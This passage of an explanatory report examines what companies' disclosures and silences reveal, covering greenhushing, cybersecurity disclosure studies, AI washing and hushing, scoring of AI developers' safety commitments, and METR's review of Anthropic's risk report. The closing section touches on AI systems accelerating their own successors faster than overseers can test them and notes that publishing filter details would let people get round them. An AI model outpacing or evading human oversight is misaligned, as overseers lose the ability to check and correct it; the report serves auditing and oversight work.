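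Where the fall begins depends heavily on the statistical model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the turning point was about 0.80 in the simplest versions, 0.72 when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, and 0.45 when they also allowed for past disclosure. The median company scored 0.42. Greenhushing could therefore be limited to a few exceptionally active companies or extend to nearly half the sample.

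The study also misses companies that act but disclose nothing about it. Its data on internal actions come from a commercial ESG database, and such databases rely largely on what companies publish. A company that hid everything it did would score low on both measures, as would a company that did nothing.

The explanation in *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* is that speaking up attracts scrutiny, from which companies with good reputations gain little. Suppose a well-governed company passes scrutiny 90% of the time and a badly governed one 45% of the time. If investors already think a company is 90% likely to be well governed, passing raises that to 95% and failing cuts it to 62%. If they think it is 40% likely, passing raises it to 57% and failing cuts it to 11%. On average, scrutiny raises investors' confidence in a well-governed company by about 1.5 percentage points in the first case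 and 12.5 in the second. The data partly fit this account. Companies with no public controversies disclosed somewhat less than others that took as much internal action, and their disclosure began to fall at a lower level of action. The gap in disclosure was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time.

Other estimates suggest the habit is common. *Sounds of silence* (Hulbert, 2026) describes a study by five business school researchers who found that up to a quarter of companies make substantive environmental improvements and choose not to communicate them. TriplePundit describes a survey of 1,400 companies by South Pole, a climate consultancy, in which three-quarters said they were spending more on cutting emissions. In environmental services, which include renewable energy and recycling, 88% said they were reducing their messaging about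 climate targets. The survey relied on companies' own answers, and some that had abandoned their targets may have said they were only talking about them less.

### What silence told researchers

*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) divides companies into four groups according to what they say and do about the environment.

| | Does a lot | Does little |
|---|---|---|
| Says a lot | Vocal green | Greenwashing |
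| Says little | Silent green | Silent brown |

A search for missing terms can identify companies in the bottom row but can't tell which of its two cells they belong in. Companies in the silent green cell may fear accusations of greenwashing, or expect that praise for one achievement will bring demands for the next. Small companies may lack the staff to collect the data. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* also mentions research on companies that understate their environmental record because their investors favour deregulation. An AI developer with careful safety tests could similarly keep quiet about them because it worries about politicians who think such tests slow innovation.

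In the earlier invented example of 400 annual reports, a fifth of the companies had a process for managing AI risk but didn't describe it. The estimate of up to a quarter for environmental work suggests that a fifth is plausible, although nobody knows whether companies hide AI controls as often.

Leaving out part of a subject was more revealing than leaving out all of it, because ignorance or a lack of staff doesn't easily explain a gap in a long climate report. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of text-analysis methods, describes a study of banks that disclosed little about the fossil-fuel industry despite their large investments in it. Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, argue that US companies with poor environmental records respond to pressure to disclose by publishing information of little financial importance and withholding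 information that investors would act on, and they find support for this in their data.

The banks' silence also meant that they preferred not to describe their dealings with fossil-fuel companies. If an insurer explains how it tests its marketing model for bias but never mentions the model that decides claims, the auditor should ask the company about the claims model first, without assuming that it doesn't exist or that nobody tests it.

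## What cybersecurity disclosures predicted

Cybersecurity disclosure is the closest precedent for AI disclosure. Both risks come from complicated technology that outsiders can't easily inspect, and both can hurt customers as well as shareholders. Researchers can also count data breaches, so they can check whether companies that disclosed the risk had more or fewer of them.

The SEC has tightened its rules on cybersecurity disclosure three times, so we can compare what a company's silence meant when the duty to disclose was weak and when it was strong. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on when companies should disclose cyber risks and incidents. In 2018 it added guidance that also warned insiders not to trade on incidents the public didn't know about. In 2023 it adopted a binding rule that put incident reports on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, and annual descriptions of cyber risk management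 in a new section of the 10-K, Item 1C.

Companies responded quickly to the first guidance. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca and colleagues, 2020) found that 29% of the US companies studied discussed cyber risk in Item 1A in 2007 and 39% in 2010. The share was above 66% by 2012 and about 90% by 2018.

The records of attacks are incomplete. Florackis and colleagues took their records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects reports of data breaches, and kept only attacks in which hackers obtained personal information. A ransomware attack that stopped a factory but exposed no personal data would be excluded. Many attacks also never become public, so a company that monitors its systems well and reports honestly may look worse in the data than one that never noticed the intruders.

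### Warnings before and after the 2011 guidance

In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), Haapamäki and Sihvonen review earlier research and report that before 2011 most companies didn't mention cyber risk, and those that did usually faced a real threat. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) trained a program that correctly matched the wording of companies' security risk factors to later breach announcements about 77% of the time. Companies that wrote about reducing the risk were less likely to announce a breach later. This is rare evidence that text can reveal how well a company protects itself, but it comes from a time when few rules governed what companies wrote.

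Li, No and Wang (2018) found that the link between disclosing cyber risk and later suffering a breach weakened after the 2011 guidance. This can happen without any change in security. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 companies are likely targets with a 10% chance of a breach each year, and the other 800 have a 2% chance. At first, 300 companies warn of cyber risk, and half of them are likely targets. After the guidance, 900 companies warn of it, so fewer than a quarter of them can be likely targets.

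| | Companies | Likely targets among them | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: warned | 300 | 150 | 18 | 6.0% |
| Before: silent | 700 | 50 | 18 | 2.6% |
| After: warned | 900 | 195 | 34 | 3.7% |
| After: silent | 100 | 5 | 2 | 2.4% |

Before the guidance, companies that warned of cybersecurity risk had a breach rate 2.3 times as high as companies that didn't. Afterward the ratio fell to 1.6, because hundreds of low-risk companies added the same warning paragraph.

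Once nearly every company mentions a risk, researchers need to look at how much each company writes and which words it uses. Adams and Moore (2025) note in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* that Li, No and Wang also found more incidents at companies with longer cyber disclosures.

### Resemblance to companies that hackers attacked

Florackis and colleagues scored companies on how closely their wording resembled that of recent victims. Their method has four steps:

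1. Extract the sentences on cyber risk from Item 1A. The word "attack" counts only if the same sentence contains "cyber" and doesn't contain "terrorist".
2. Reduce the words to their roots and count how often each of 3,210 roots occurs.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between these counts and those of each company that suffered a major attack in the previous year.
4. Average the similarities to get the company's score.

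Researchers identified 175 attacks and used the 69 that received major news coverage as the standard for comparison. Companies that wrote nothing about cyber risk scored zero. They made up 49% of companies in 2011 and 11% in 2018.

The scores covered 5,534 companies from 2007 to 2018, for a total of 35,308 annual observations. Companies with scores one standard deviation higher were about 93% more likely to be attacked the following year, after controlling for size, industry, governance and earlier attacks. The result also held for smaller attacks, whose victims' disclosures were not used as the basis for comparison.

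Recorded attacks were rare, so even a nearly doubled probability was low. With 175 attacks in about 35,000 observations, the average probability was around 0.5% a year, and the probability for a high-scoring company was around 1%. The score can improve a ranking of companies by risk, but an auditor who predicted an attack at any particular high-scoring company would nearly always be wrong.

In *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023) looked for a similar link in 348,393 transcripts of earnings calls from about 13,000 companies. They started with 275 terms from three official cybersecurity glossaries and kept the 117 for which companies that used the term were more likely to suffer an attack in the next four quarters. Companies that used any of these terms in a call had about 34% higher odds of an attack in the next quarter. Over two years, the odds were 62% higher for companies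 that used cyber terms near legal ones.

These figures are probably too high, because Jamilov and colleagues chose the terms for their success in predicting the same attacks. Of the terms with a measurable link to attacks, 117 pointed towards more attacks and 63 towards fewer. If none of the 180 had any real connection with attacks, about 90 would have pointed towards more attacks by chance. Some of the 117 therefore probably do help predict attacks, but measuring how much would require a new set of attacks. The list also includes "data", "software" and "app", which suggest that a company uses a lot of technology but don't indicate how well it protects that technology.

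Unlike annual reports, earnings calls let analysts ask questions. On a call after the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, someone asked whether insurance would cover most of the cost, and a manager declined to say how much insurance the company had. Listeners still learned that the company was insured, whereas readers of an annual report that omits the subject can't tell whether the company has insurance.

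### Exposure and control

In all these studies, companies that wrote or talked more about cyber risk generally suffered more attacks. That would be strange if the text measured how well companies manage the risk, but the chance of a breach has two parts:

probability of a breach = probability of a serious attempt × probability that it succeeds

Exposure is whatever attracts attempts and makes them costly, such as a large store of customer data. Control is whatever makes attempts fail. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of a serious attempt each year and defences that would stop nine attempts in ten, while a quarry operator has a 5% chance and defences that would stop six in ten. The bank's chance of a breach is 5% (0.50 × 0.10) and the quarry operator's is 2% (0.05 × 0.40). If the bank writes four pages on cyber risk and the quarry operator writes nothing, the difference in length correctly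 predicts that the bank is more likely to suffer a breach. An auditor who also took it as a sign that the bank had weaker defences would be wrong, because the bank's defences would stop a larger share of attempts.

Several of Florackis and colleagues' results suggest that their score mostly measures exposure. High scorers were larger, spent more on research and were more likely to have trade secrets. They were concentrated in industries that depend on information technology, such as telecommunications, finance and retail, where 71% of the attacks occurred. The pharmacy company Walgreens Boots Alliance scored highest, and it acknowledged that it and its business partners had experienced threats to their data. The timber company Weyerhaeuser scored lowest, and it wrote that it and its service providers had adequate security measures. Florackis and colleagues conclude that low scorers manage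 the risk adequately and face little of it. Their evidence supports the claim about low risk better than the claim about good management, because a timber company attracts fewer hackers than a pharmacy company whatever its defences.

Scores may even rise with better oversight. Companies with more independent directors, a separate risk committee and more shares held by institutional investors had higher scores. Of the company reports that mentioned cyberattack insurance, 80% had above-average scores. Missing disclosure can therefore be a sign of both a lower chance of attack and weaker oversight, so an auditor has to decide in advance which of the two to measure.

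Florackis and colleagues list three reasons a company might write nothing about cyber risk: it has no such concerns, it is unaware of the danger, or it discloses poorly. Comparing the company with others of similar size and industry helps rule out the first reason but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

Researchers who want to measure control usually look beyond the text of disclosures. Adams and Moore describe a survey of Israeli companies in which those with more security controls were significantly less likely to suffer an incident. Other researchers scanned companies' networks from outside and found that those with more open ports (points through which computers accept connections) had more trouble with botnets (networks of hijacked computers). In these studies, companies with more control had fewer incidents, as one would expect.

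### The SolarWinds attack

In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had compromised its systems and, through them, many of its clients, including US government agencies. Florackis and colleagues had first submitted their paper before the attack, so they used it as a new test in a 2022 revision. They took each company's score from its 2018 filing, or from 2017 if that was missing.

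Over the three days around the announcement, shares in the highest-scoring companies returned about 1.5 percentage points less than shares in the lowest-scoring ones, after adjusting for market movements. To find out which companies the attack had affected, Florackis and colleagues searched the 8-Ks filed afterwards and found no client that had disclosed the breach. An auditor who relied on those filings would have concluded that the attack had affected no listed client.

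They instead used a commercial database of business relationships to identify 38 listed customers of SolarWinds. These customers had higher scores than other companies. But they were not necessarily victims of the attack, and companies that buy software for managing large networks tend to be heavy users of technology. The test confirms that the score detects exposure to this kind of attack, although it provides no evidence about which customers had protected themselves.

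Maréchal and Monnet (2024), in *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia*, dispute the result on share prices. They used a neural network to score companies by comparing each paragraph of their 10-Ks with 785 descriptions of hacking techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. They sorted the companies into five groups by score and found no statistically significant abnormal returns around the announcement. Only the group with the highest scores had shares that didn't fall.

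Maréchal and Monnet suggest that the attack affected too few companies to move the average of a group of more than 600. Investors may also have bought shares connected with cybersecurity, and a score built from hacking techniques might rate sellers of security software highly. Their study used a different score and tested only share prices, so it does not contradict the finding about SolarWinds' customers. But it shows that the share price result depends on how researchers measure cyber risk, so an auditor shouldn't rely on that result.

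Florackis and colleagues found higher returns for high-scoring companies over the whole period, up to 8.3% a year. Celeny and Maréchal (2024) also object, in *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns*, that the score is based on companies that hackers had already attacked. The returns may therefore reflect share prices recovering after an attack rather than compensation for a risk investors foresaw.

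### What 61 victims of ransomware wrote

Adams and Moore used a database of ransomware incidents between 2018 and 2021 to identify 61 US public companies that had been attacked. From these companies' 314 annual reports for 2018 to 2023, they extracted 7,681 statements on cybersecurity and sorted them into four categories: possible risks, measures to reduce risk, damage from incidents, and responses to incidents. Two people independently coded a sample of 595 statements, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69.

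The figures are for companies, not filings, so the number of reports that mentioned the attacks is unknown. Of the 61 companies, 75% used the word "ransomware" in at least one report, so about 15 never did. In the report for the year of the attack, 87% of companies described damage from some cyber incident, but only 55% described how they had responded to one.

A company may disclose a ransomware attack without using the word "ransomware". The furniture maker Steelcase wrote that it had "detected a cyber-attack" and shut down its operations worldwide, delaying about $60 million of revenue. A search for "ransomware" would miss that sentence. The cash machine maker Diebold Nixdorf was less forthcoming. After its attack, it greatly expanded its list of possible risks, but the only thing it wrote about actual harm was that past incidents had not had a material effect.

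The table compares the dangers that companies warned about before the attack with the damage they reported.

| Subject | Warned of it before the attack | Reported it as damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 18% | 61% |
| Business disruption | 94% | 78% |
| Financial loss | 86% | 78% |
| Loss or theft of information | 92% | 49% |
| Legal costs | 78% | 44% |
| Harm to reputation | 90% | 27% |

Companies warned of general consequences so often that the warnings had no clear relationship with the damage that followed. By contrast, 82% of these companies had not named ransomware as a danger before attackers hit them. Adams and Moore attribute this partly to how fast the threat grew in 2020 and 2021. AI auditors should likewise expect companies to be slow to name new kinds of harm, including harms they are about to suffer.

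In the year before the attack, every victim except Steelcase wrote something about cybersecurity (48 of 49, or 98%). About 90% of US companies in Florackis and colleagues' data discussed cyber risk by 2018, so silent companies may have been less likely than the rest to become victims, which would fit the exposure argument. The comparison is rough because the two studies searched different parts of the 10-K and only one victim was silent.

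Adams and Moore also asked whether companies that had described their defences fared better. Before the attack, only 4 of the 14 companies that put a dollar figure on their losses had described measures to reduce cyber risk, compared with 26 of the 47 that gave no figure. This fits the idea that descriptions of defences reflect real ones, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

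A missing dollar figure is also poor evidence of a small loss. Nine of the 14 companies that gave a figure mentioned insurance for the incident, compared with 7 of the other 47. Adams and Moore suggest that companies learn what an attack cost when they make an insurance claim, so some of the companies that gave no figure may never have calculated their losses.

Calling an incident immaterial didn't reveal much about its size either. Among the 14 companies that gave a loss figure, the median was $17.9 million for the 6 that called the incident immaterial and $44.5 million for the other 8. With so few companies, that difference wasn't statistically significant. Every company in the study had been attacked, so the study can't show whether any wording makes an attack less likely.

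### What the 2023 rule added

Item 1C requires companies to describe the controls that Item 1A leaves out. In February 2024, AT&T warned in Item 1A that cyberattacks could seriously harm its business, and in Item 1C it described the audit committee's oversight and a large security team. In July it reported on Form 8-K that in April hackers had copied records of customers' calls and texts. The description of its governance may have been accurate, but it didn't show that the company was safe.

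Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined the 10-Ks that 3,440 companies filed in 2024, the first year of Item 1C. Companies added new material without moving the old text out of Item 1A. The median company kept 26 sentences on cybersecurity in Item 1A and wrote 29 more in Item 1C. About 76% of the sentences in Item 1A described possible harm. In Item 1C, 43% described processes for managing risk, 20% described the board's oversight and 13% described the role of managers.

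The change was even clearer among the ransomware victims. Outside Item 1C, 72% of their reports for 2023 described some measure to reduce cyber risk, and the median company wrote a single statement. Including Item 1C, the share was 96% and the median was 19 statements. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2023, and it applied to financial years ending from mid-December. Companies are unlikely to have built all those controls in five months, so they probably wrote little about them earlier largely because they had no duty to describe them. Some of the new text may still be padding.

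Haapamäki and Sihvonen measured the length, specificity and "bloat" of each Item 1C, where bloat is the share of the text that disappears when a language model summarises it. The median section had 710 words. Companies worth more than $10 billion averaged about 900 words, and those worth less than $10 million averaged about 500. Larger and more profitable companies were more specific, as were companies with a risk committee and, to a lesser extent, clients of the four largest accounting firms. Companies also tended to match their competitors in length and specificity. Together, these factors explained only 16% to 18% of the variation.

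Neither past cyber incidents nor known weaknesses in a company's IT controls had a detectable influence on any of the three measures. When disclosure was voluntary, a past breach was one of the strongest predictors of what a company wrote. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule now makes every company describe its governance, whether or not it has suffered an attack. *Cybersecurity Show-and-Tell* (Varghese, Tosyali and Hansen, 2025) did find that past breaches were associated with particular themes in the new disclosures. The two findings are compatible because a breached company can write about different subjects at the same length and with the same number of names and figures.

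For an auditor, a long and specific Item 1C is therefore mainly a sign of a large company with similar competitors. It would be wrong to rank a small manufacturer below a large bank on this basis. Haapamäki and Sihvonen leave open whether anything in Item 1C predicts later attacks, which is the most important test for judging control.

Investors barely reacted to the new sections. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined share prices and trading volume over three days for 1,204 filings that didn't coincide with earnings announcements. Neither was significantly related to the length, specificity or bloat of Item 1C. Cybersecurity didn't become more prominent in analysts' questions to US companies afterwards, relative to companies outside the rule. Investors also didn't download amended 10-Ks significantly more often when the amendment added a missing Item 1C, but there were only 11 such amendments.

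Investors react more to news of an actual attack. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) reports that share prices generally fell after companies disclosed material incidents under the 2023 rule, and that small companies' shares fell more. Investors may ignore Item 1C because they find it generic, or because they already learn what they need from incident reports. Haapamäki and Sihvonen lean towards the second explanation but can't rule out the first.

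Investors do seem to notice silence when they know there is something to discuss. Haapamäki and Sihvonen describe a study by Chen, Henry and Jiang (2023) of companies that had suffered a data breach. Share prices fell when the company's next 10-K didn't expand its discussion of cyber risk, and hardly moved when it did. An auditor can do the same for AI by checking whether companies with a publicly known AI failure cover it in their next annual report.

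### Silence as a security decision

Saying nothing about cybersecurity can protect a company from attackers, because hackers who know which systems it monitors can work out which ones it doesn't. Business groups raised this objection when the SEC proposed the 2023 rule, and the SEC allows companies to leave out technical details of an incident that would hamper their response. Haapamäki and Sihvonen conclude that a vague disclosure may be a sign of sound risk management rather than poor governance.

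Their own data offer only limited support for this as the main reason for vagueness. If companies were protecting their defences, those facing the greatest cyber risk should have written the least. But companies that appeared more exposed to cyber risk, judging by their earnings calls, wrote longer sections that were about as specific as everyone else's. Companies facing more legal risk wrote shorter and less specific ones. This suggests that companies were vague more from fear of lawsuits than from fear of hackers, although the two motives overlap, since an attack that exploits a published detail could also lead to a lawsuit. Four industry experts whom Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed named both fear of lawsuits and the sensitivity of the information.

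The security argument also applies to only some information. Hackers would benefit from a list of systems that lack the latest security updates, but hardly from the name of the board committee that oversees cybersecurity. Similarly, an AI developer has good reason not to publish exactly how its filters recognise a request for help with a weapon, because people would use the description to get around them. Naming the manager who can stop a release, or giving the date of the last outside test, carries much less risk.

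An auditor can therefore divide the checklist before searching into subjects whose omission counts as a gap, such as the name of a responsible manager, and subjects whose omission doesn't, such as how a filter works. A regulator can ask to see details of the second kind in private. Haapamäki and Sihvonen note that the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, relies on documentation that companies don't publish.

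## Company AI statements tested against hiring, patents and inside reviews

Researchers have checked ordinary companies' AI statements against counts of their AI patents and of employees with AI skills. Outside reviewers have checked a few AI developers' statements by reading internal documents and questioning staff, which is closer to what a regulator can do with unpublished files.

### Earnings calls against résumés

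Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, followed 721 US companies from 2016 to mid-2024 and compared what their executives said about AI with whom the companies employed. Washing means saying more than one does. Li measured talk in three steps:

1. For each year, train word embeddings on that year's earnings calls and list the 100 terms closest to "AI". Generative AI terms became prominent on the list in 2023.
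2. Take the passages of executives' prepared remarks that contain these terms and have ChatGPT answer questions about them. Keep a passage only if the company is currently investing in its own AI and needs staff with AI skills to do it. This removes passages about outsourcing and future plans.
3. Count the terms that remain, giving more weight to those closer to "AI":

talk = 100 × sum of (similarity to "AI" × number of uses) / total words

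If executives use "machine learning" twice (similarity 0.8) and "chatbot" once (0.5) in 5,000 words, the company scores 0.042. That is high, since at least three-quarters of company-quarters (one company in one quarter) scored zero and only 5% scored above 0.048.

To measure staff, Li used résumé data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. A position counts as AI-related if its description contains at least one term from that year's list:

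staff = 100 × AI positions / all positions with descriptions in the previous quarter

A company with 10 AI positions out of 2,500 scores 0.4, which was about the average.

Li then checked both measures against AI patents, dated by when companies applied for them. Companies with AI staff one standard deviation higher (about 1.2% of the workforce) filed roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter, and the link held for two years. More talk was associated with about 3% fewer patents. Li concludes that talk has no significant relationship with patents, but the regression table shows this small negative relationship as statistically significant. The Southern Methodist University working paper found, by contrast, that substantiated claims about a company's own AI were associated with later patents. Li left out information and technology companies and used only prepared remarks, which may explain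 part of the difference.

### Two ways to ask whether talk predicts hiring

Li's main finding is that when a company talked about AI more than it usually did, its share of AI staff was no higher than usual over the next two years.

Companies that talked more about AI later had more AI staff than others in the same industry and quarter, after allowing for size and other characteristics. Li estimated a separate effect for talk in each of the eight previous quarters. Together, the estimates imply that a company that talked one standard deviation more in all eight had about 0.67 standard deviations more AI staff. That is about 0.8% of the workforce, or twice the average share. When a company is compared with itself, the same sum is 0.002.

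Li considers the comparison between companies misleading because larger and better-funded companies both talk more about AI and hire more AI staff. That objection holds if the question is whether a company follows its talk with hiring. But an auditor who only wants to know which of two companies has more AI staff can still use talk as a guide, whatever the reason for the link. The comparison within companies also had little change to detect. Allowing for fixed differences between companies raised the share of staffing variation explained by the model from 27% to 93%, so most companies' shares of AI staff moved little relative to the gaps between companies.

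Before 2019, talk about AI predicted AI staffing even within companies, but after 2019 it didn't. The share of companies that mentioned AI on calls rose from almost none in 2016 to about 20% by mid-2024. These mentions may have become less informative as they became more common, which also happened with warnings about cyber risk after 2011.

Some executives had a financial reason to talk about AI, because share prices rose slightly more around earnings announcements when a company had talked more about it, whether or not the company had AI staff. After ChatGPT came out, companies whose chief executives gained most from a higher share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives gained least, but their AI staff grew little more, if at all. AI-focused funds were no more likely to hold companies that talked about AI but had no AI staff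 over the following year. By contrast, the diversity study by Baker and colleagues found that ESG-focused investors rewarded companies that talked about diversity more than their staffing justified.

### AI staff at companies that said nothing

Li's main sample contains only companies that mentioned AI on at least one call, so the main results don't cover companies that never did. But Li's summary tables allow two rough estimates.

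At least half of the 20,135 company-quarters in the main sample had some AI staff, and at least three-quarters had a talk score of zero. So in at least a quarter of the company-quarters (50% + 75% − 100%), the company had AI staff but said nothing about its current in-house AI.

The second comes from a wider sample of 2,094 companies, in which Li compared those that ever talked about AI with those that never did. Companies that had AI staff at some point account for 25,087 company-quarters, while companies that ever talked about AI account for 17,929. At least 7,158 company-quarters must therefore come from companies that had AI staff but never mentioned AI. That is about 24% of the 30,278 company-quarters from companies that never mentioned AI, and the true share is higher if some of the companies that talked about AI had no AI staff.

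These estimates count a company as having AI staff if even one employee wrote "machine learning" in a job description. They count executives as silent if they discussed AI only when an analyst asked about it, because Li left out the question session. Even so, the estimates show that a company's failure to mention AI is poor evidence that it doesn't use AI, and a company that uses AI has at least some risk to manage.

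### Washing and hushing as a difference in rank

AI hushing, the opposite of AI washing, is when a company understates what it does with AI. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, measured both with one score for 3,862 US companies from 2011 to 2023. Each year, Ju compared each company with its peers, an average of about 120 companies that described similar products in their 10-Ks.

Ju ranked companies from 1 to 10 on how heavily they used AI terms in the business section of the 10-K, counting only sentences that also contained an investment term. This was meant to exclude companies that discussed AI trends in general. Ju also ranked them from 1 to 10 on the share of their US employees with LinkedIn profiles who listed at least one of 67 AI skills. The score is

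discordance = disclosure rank − staff rank

Three invented insurers show how it works.

| Insurer | Disclosure rank | Staff rank | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | +6 | Washing |
| B | 2 | 8 | −6 | Hushing |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | Says little, does little |

An auditor who reads only the 10-Ks can't tell B from C.

Ju validated the score in three ways. Buying shares in the companies with the lowest scores and betting against those with the highest produced unusually high returns over the next one to two years, as expected if investors had believed the washers and overlooked the hushers. Among companies with positive scores, shareholder lawsuits over AI washing were concentrated in the fifth with the highest scores. Analysts disagreed more and made larger errors when forecasting the results of companies at either extreme.

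These tests support the score better as a measure of AI washing than of AI hushing. Only the lawsuits give direct outside evidence about particular companies, and AI-washing suits don't target companies for saying too little. The returns come from a combined bet on both groups, so most of the profit could have come from the washers. The analysts' errors also combine the two extremes.

Ju found that the amount companies disclosed had a negligible and statistically insignificant relationship with their share of AI staff. Ju also reports that an effect of 0.784 points equals 14.9% of a standard deviation, so the standard deviation of the scores is about 5.3. The difference between two unrelated rankings, each spread evenly from 1 to 10, would have a standard deviation of about 4.1. The rankings therefore seem to have agreed no better than chance.

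Part of that disagreement comes from how Ju built the sample. Ju dropped every company-year with neither AI disclosure nor AI staff, the cases in which silence was accurate, because washing and hushing don't apply there. Every silent company left in the data had AI staff, so the sample can't show how often silent companies have none. The weak relationship therefore doesn't prove that silence is uninformative.

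The scores are also relative to peers, so they would stay the same if every insurer wrote twice as much about AI next year and hired nobody. A husher in Ju's data is a company that says less about AI than peers with a similar share of AI staff, and that may be a difference in style.

Ju compared each company's accumulated research spending with that of its competitors and found that companies whose rivals were further ahead tended towards washing. Pressure from rivals was associated with more AI staff and more disclosure, but disclosure rose more. The effect was stronger at companies whose disclosures contained more boilerplate. In theory, competition could lead to hushing because rivals can learn from what a company discloses. On average, fear of rivals looks like a weaker excuse for silence about AI use than this theory suggests, though it may still explain the silence of particular companies.

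An audit of AI risk can miss hushers, companies that say little about their AI work, if it selects companies by what they disclose. An auditor who studies only companies that mention AI when describing their products will leave out insurer B, which has more AI staff than most of its peers but has told investors almost nothing about AI. The auditor could include it by also selecting companies with AI staff on LinkedIn.

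### What staff counts miss

In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) warns that AI datasets measure different activities, such as inventing AI, using it, building it in-house or outsourcing it. A hospital that buys AI software to read scans may employ nobody with AI skills. Ju's score could then class the hospital as an AI washer, even if it describes the software truthfully. Li's questions about outsourcing avoid this error but don't cover the hospital's statements. The hospital still has to check that the software reads scans correctly.

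Ju acknowledges that employees may exaggerate their AI skills on their résumés, and argues that this would make washing harder to find because it inflates the staff measure. That is reassuring about Ju's main result, but it would also make hushing look more common, since a company whose employees exaggerate will seem to be hiding something.

Companies' statements about AI can also be checked against their investment. In *AI Hype or Reality?*, a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025) compared AI talk on earnings calls with the investment companies reported in their 10-Ks. They had already found that sentences mentioning AI increased more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release and were mostly positive. Investment figures are harder to inflate than job descriptions because auditors check the accounts. But company accounts rarely show AI spending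 separately, so a company that talks about AI and spends money on a warehouse may appear to be investing in AI.

Li, Ju, and Kalyani and colleagues compare companies' statements about using AI with evidence of actual use. Their results apply to AI risk only by analogy, because how accurately a company describes its AI products does not establish how carefully it tests them.

Researchers could adapt the same methods to risk by counting employees whose job descriptions mention validating models, auditing algorithms or AI governance, and comparing the count with what the company wrote about AI risk controls. A bank that describes monthly tests of its loan model should employ somebody who does them. As with any failed search, a count of zero would not prove that nobody does, because the tester's profile may say only "risk analyst".

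### Scores for developers based on public evidence

AI developers have made specific public promises, which are easier for auditors to check than general statements about AI. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Nine more companies joined later.

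Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only behaviour they had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

A company that protects its model weights but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that leaves them on an open server. Weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so even a careless company has a commercial reason to protect them. Careful companies also have a security reason not to explain their methods. Suppose half of companies have poor security, and 80% of those publish nothing about it, compared with 60% of companies with good security. A company that publishes nothing would then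 have a 57% chance of having poor security (0.8/1.4), only slightly above the original 50%.

A score of zero means much more for the commitment to report publicly on what models can do and where they fail, because a company that has published no such report has broken the commitment. A single average across the eight commitments mixes these zeros with the less informative ones. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet each commitment.

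In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Almost none set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, named a capability level at which the company would pause development, or included a systematic search for unknown risks.

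Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks. The top company, at 35%, therefore omits much that a competitor has already published, so secrecy is a poor explanation for those gaps. Secrecy, or criteria too strict for a young industry, might explain more of the remaining 48%.

The grades apply only to the documents. A developer with no published rule for pausing may have one internally, but outsiders can't hold it to a rule they haven't seen. A developer with an excellent framework may also ignore it. Checking what a developer does in practice requires access inside the company.

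### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems help build their successors, capabilities could advance faster than the company or regulators can test them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes nearly 60 pages to misalignment, not counting the appendix. It also covers the scope of redactions and a revised threshold for the automation of AI research. It would score high on most of these topics in a coverage map. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company told readers that its Claude models wrote a large majority of the code it merged, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

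*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of METR's findings, compares the public report with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

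The public statement was probably accurate as a central estimate, but it left out that the estimate was close to the threshold and that the true value might be over it. No keyword search or coverage map could have found that gap, because the report covered the subject and nobody outside the company knew the qualification existed.

The qualification mattered because of Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but concludes that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the August report.

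Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay them, though it gave them free use of its models.

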